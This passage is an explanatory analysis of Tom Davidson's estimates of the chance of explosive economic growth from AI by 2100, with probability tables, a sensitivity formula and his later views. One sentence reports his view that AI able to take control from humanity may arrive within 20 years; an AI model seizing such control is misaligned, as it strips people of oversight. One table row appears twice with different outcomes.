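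These judgments produce eight paths:

| What happens | Calculation | Chance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual worker, no bottleneck | 0.45 × 0.80 × 0.75 | 27.0% | Explosive |
| Virtual worker, bottleneck above 5% growth | 0.45 × 0.80 × 0.25 × 0.80 | 7.2% | Faster |
| Virtual worker, bottleneck below 5% growth | 0.45 × 0.80 × 0.25 × 0.20 | 1.8% | Steady |
| Virtual worker with no explosive tendency | 0.45 × 0.20 × 0.50 | 4.5% | Steady |
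| Virtual worker with no explosive tendency | 0.45 × 0.20 × 0.50 | 4.5% | Slowing |
| No virtual worker, growth explodes anyway | 0.55 × 0.02 | 1.1% | Explosive |
| No virtual worker, growth holds up | 0.55 × 0.98 × 0.35 | 18.9% | Steady |
| No virtual worker, growth slows | 0.55 × 0.98 × 0.65 | 35.0% | Slowing |

The totals are about 28 percent for explosive growth, 7 percent for faster growth, 25 percent for steady growth and 40 percent for slowing growth. Davidson rounded them to roughly 30, 8, 25 and 40 percent to avoid seeming precise, so the reported figures add up to 103. Although he took explosive growth seriously, he considered slowing growth the most likely outcome.

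### Which inputs matter most

The probability of explosive growth reduces to a short formula:

P = v × t × b + (1 − v) × u

Here v is the chance of a virtual worker by 2080, t is the chance that it tends to cause explosive growth, b is the chance that no bottleneck prevents this, and u is the chance of explosive growth without a virtual worker. The table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at Davidson's values:

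| Input changed | New value | Chance of explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 28% |
| Virtual worker by 2080 (45%) | 15%, as in Davidson's earlier report | 11% |
| | 70%, as in Cotra's best guess | 43% |
| | Near certainty | 60% |
| Tendency to cause explosive growth (80%) | 50% | 18% |
| | 100% | 35% |
| No bottleneck (75%) | 25% | 10% |
| | 50% | 19% |
| | 95% | 35% |
| Explosive growth without a virtual worker (2%) | 10% | 33% |

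The date when capable AI arrives has the largest effect on the probability, and economics can't predict that date. Most of the report's own analysis concerns whether such AI would tend to cause explosive growth, but complete certainty that it would do so would raise the probability by only seven percentage points. The estimate for bottlenecks is almost entirely a judgment call, and changing it alone could lower the probability to 10 percent.

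Cotra gave transformative AI an 80 percent chance by 2100. Putting her best guess for 2080 into the formula gives 43 percent, so disagreement about dates explains only part of the gap between her estimate and Davidson's. Most of the remaining gap comes from Davidson's doubts that capable AI would speed up growth so much.

Someone nearly certain that AI will arrive by 2080 could still put the chance of explosive growth above 60 percent. The formula treats the arrival of AI and its effect on growth as separate questions, but an earlier arrival leaves more time to overcome obstacles. A 20-year political delay would leave 45 years for growth to take off before 2100 if a virtual worker arrived in 2035, but none if it arrived in 2080. Someone who expects AI soon should therefore also raise their estimate of the chance that explosive growth follows before 2100.

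If capable AI had only a 10 percent chance of causing explosive growth, the report's overall probability would be about 6 percent using Davidson's estimates of when such AI will arrive. It could never exceed 10 percent, however soon AI arrived. In recent surveys, many economists gave answers that suggest a chance this low or lower, so better forecasts of when AI will arrive wouldn't settle their disagreement with Davidson.

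### Why the main text says "more than 10 percent"

Davidson wrote that on another day he might have put the chance of explosive growth as low as 15 percent or as high as 60. Modest changes to two inputs can produce either number. A 30 percent chance of a virtual worker and a 45 percent chance that explosive growth follows give about 15 percent. Raising these to 80 and 75 percent gives about 60 percent.

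The main text claims only that the chance of explosive growth is more than 10 percent, which Davidson considered more robust than his best guess of 30 percent. It puts the chance that sufficient AI arrives in time at more than 30 percent, and the chance that this AI then causes explosive growth at more than one third. Multiplying the two gives more than 10 percent, which was enough to answer someone who dismissed explosive growth entirely. Davidson's companion post, dated eight days before the report, also puts the chance at 10 percent or more, but its best guess is 25 percent.

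If only one input changes, it has to change a lot to bring the probability below the 10 percent floor. The chance of a virtual worker would have to fall from 45 to below 14 percent, or the chance that explosive growth follows from 60 to below 20 percent. But being moderately more skeptical about both is also enough, since halving the two numbers reduces the probability to about 8 percent.

Davidson's best guess was also deliberately cautious in three places. He set the deadline for AI at 2080, although he expected growth to respond within years. He used 60 percent for the chance that explosive growth would follow, though his direct guess was 75 percent. He also gave explosive growth without a virtual worker only a 2 percent chance, while calling 5 to 10 percent reasonable.

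Removing all this caution raises the result to about 44 percent. Moving the deadline to 2100 raises Cotra's best guess by ten points and the figure in Davidson's earlier report by five. If Davidson's discounted version of Cotra's figure also rises by ten points and the survey figure stays the same, the chance of a virtual worker becomes 52 percent. Davidson puts the chance of explosive growth at 75 percent if a virtual worker is developed and 10 percent if not, which gives a total of 44 percent. The difference between 30 and 44 percent therefore comes from how cautious Davidson chose to be, not from a change in the evidence.

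### Davidson's later views

By May 2023, Davidson had become more confident that capable AI would come soon and that it would transform growth. When 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, asked him in an interview whether growth ten times faster would be the default once AI matched human abilities, he said, "I think it is a default." He also thought it fairly likely that people would develop AI capable of taking control from humanity within 20 years. This was a much shorter timeline than in 2021, when he estimated a 45 percent chance of a virtual worker by 2080.

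He gave no new probability of explosive growth by 2100 in the interview. As an illustration, combining a 90 percent chance of a virtual worker by 2080 with his earlier direct guess of a 75 percent chance that explosive growth would follow gives about 68 percent.

He also said more to 80,000 Hours about bottlenecks than he had in the report:

- **Experiments.** AI systems could plan every experiment in great detail, learn more from the results, and direct people who keep laboratories running around the clock. Going from eight hours a day to 24 would triple the number of experiments, but a laboratory can make that gain only once. It also doesn't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years, and Davidson agreed that experiments on people would be especially hard to speed up.
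- **Materials.** If robots weighed 50 kilograms each and factories produced the same total weight of robots as they now do of cars, they would make about a billion robots a year. This is a good answer to doubts about the quantity of metal, but a weaker one to doubts about chips, motors or other specialized parts.
- **Harder research.** The scientific workforce had grown by 4 or 5 percent a year for 80 years while technological progress slowed slightly. Davidson argued that a workforce of AI systems and robots might double every year. With φ at −2.1, that would sustain technological progress of about 25 percent a year. The additional robots would also produce goods, so total output could grow faster than technology.

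These answers make a permanent bottleneck less likely, but they are arguments about what AI could do and include no measurements of how fast mines, factories or clinical trials could expand.

In later research, Davidson has addressed some of the gaps. According to his profile at Forethought, the research organization where he now works, he has written about whether shortages of computing power or the need to retrain models would prevent AI from rapidly improving itself. According to the title of his September 2026 article, data bottlenecks will slow such an "intelligence explosion" but won't prevent it. Most of this work concerns progress in AI, so it is more relevant to when a virtual worker might arrive than to the 25 percent chance that something else holds back the economy.

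Korinek, who reviewed the 2021 report, also worked on the 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues, in which fast enough automation overcomes bottlenecks. That result supports the 80 percent figure more than the 75 percent figure, because the model covers tasks that are slow to automate but can't show whether governments would restrict AI.

Other recent work gives reasons for caution about the models and the timing. Epoch AI points out that standard growth models assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. In practice, a project can use more researchers only if they can divide the work and combine the results. A billion AI researchers might therefore achieve much less than the models imply, although Epoch AI still expects automated research to cause a technological explosion.

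Charles Jones expects weak links to cause a delay, which also casts doubt on the 20 years that Davidson allowed between the arrival of a virtual worker and explosive growth. If the gap were 40 years, a virtual worker would have to arrive by 2060 for explosive growth to occur by 2100. The longer gap would greatly lower the estimate for someone who expects a virtual worker in the 2070s, but hardly change it for someone who expects one in the 2030s.
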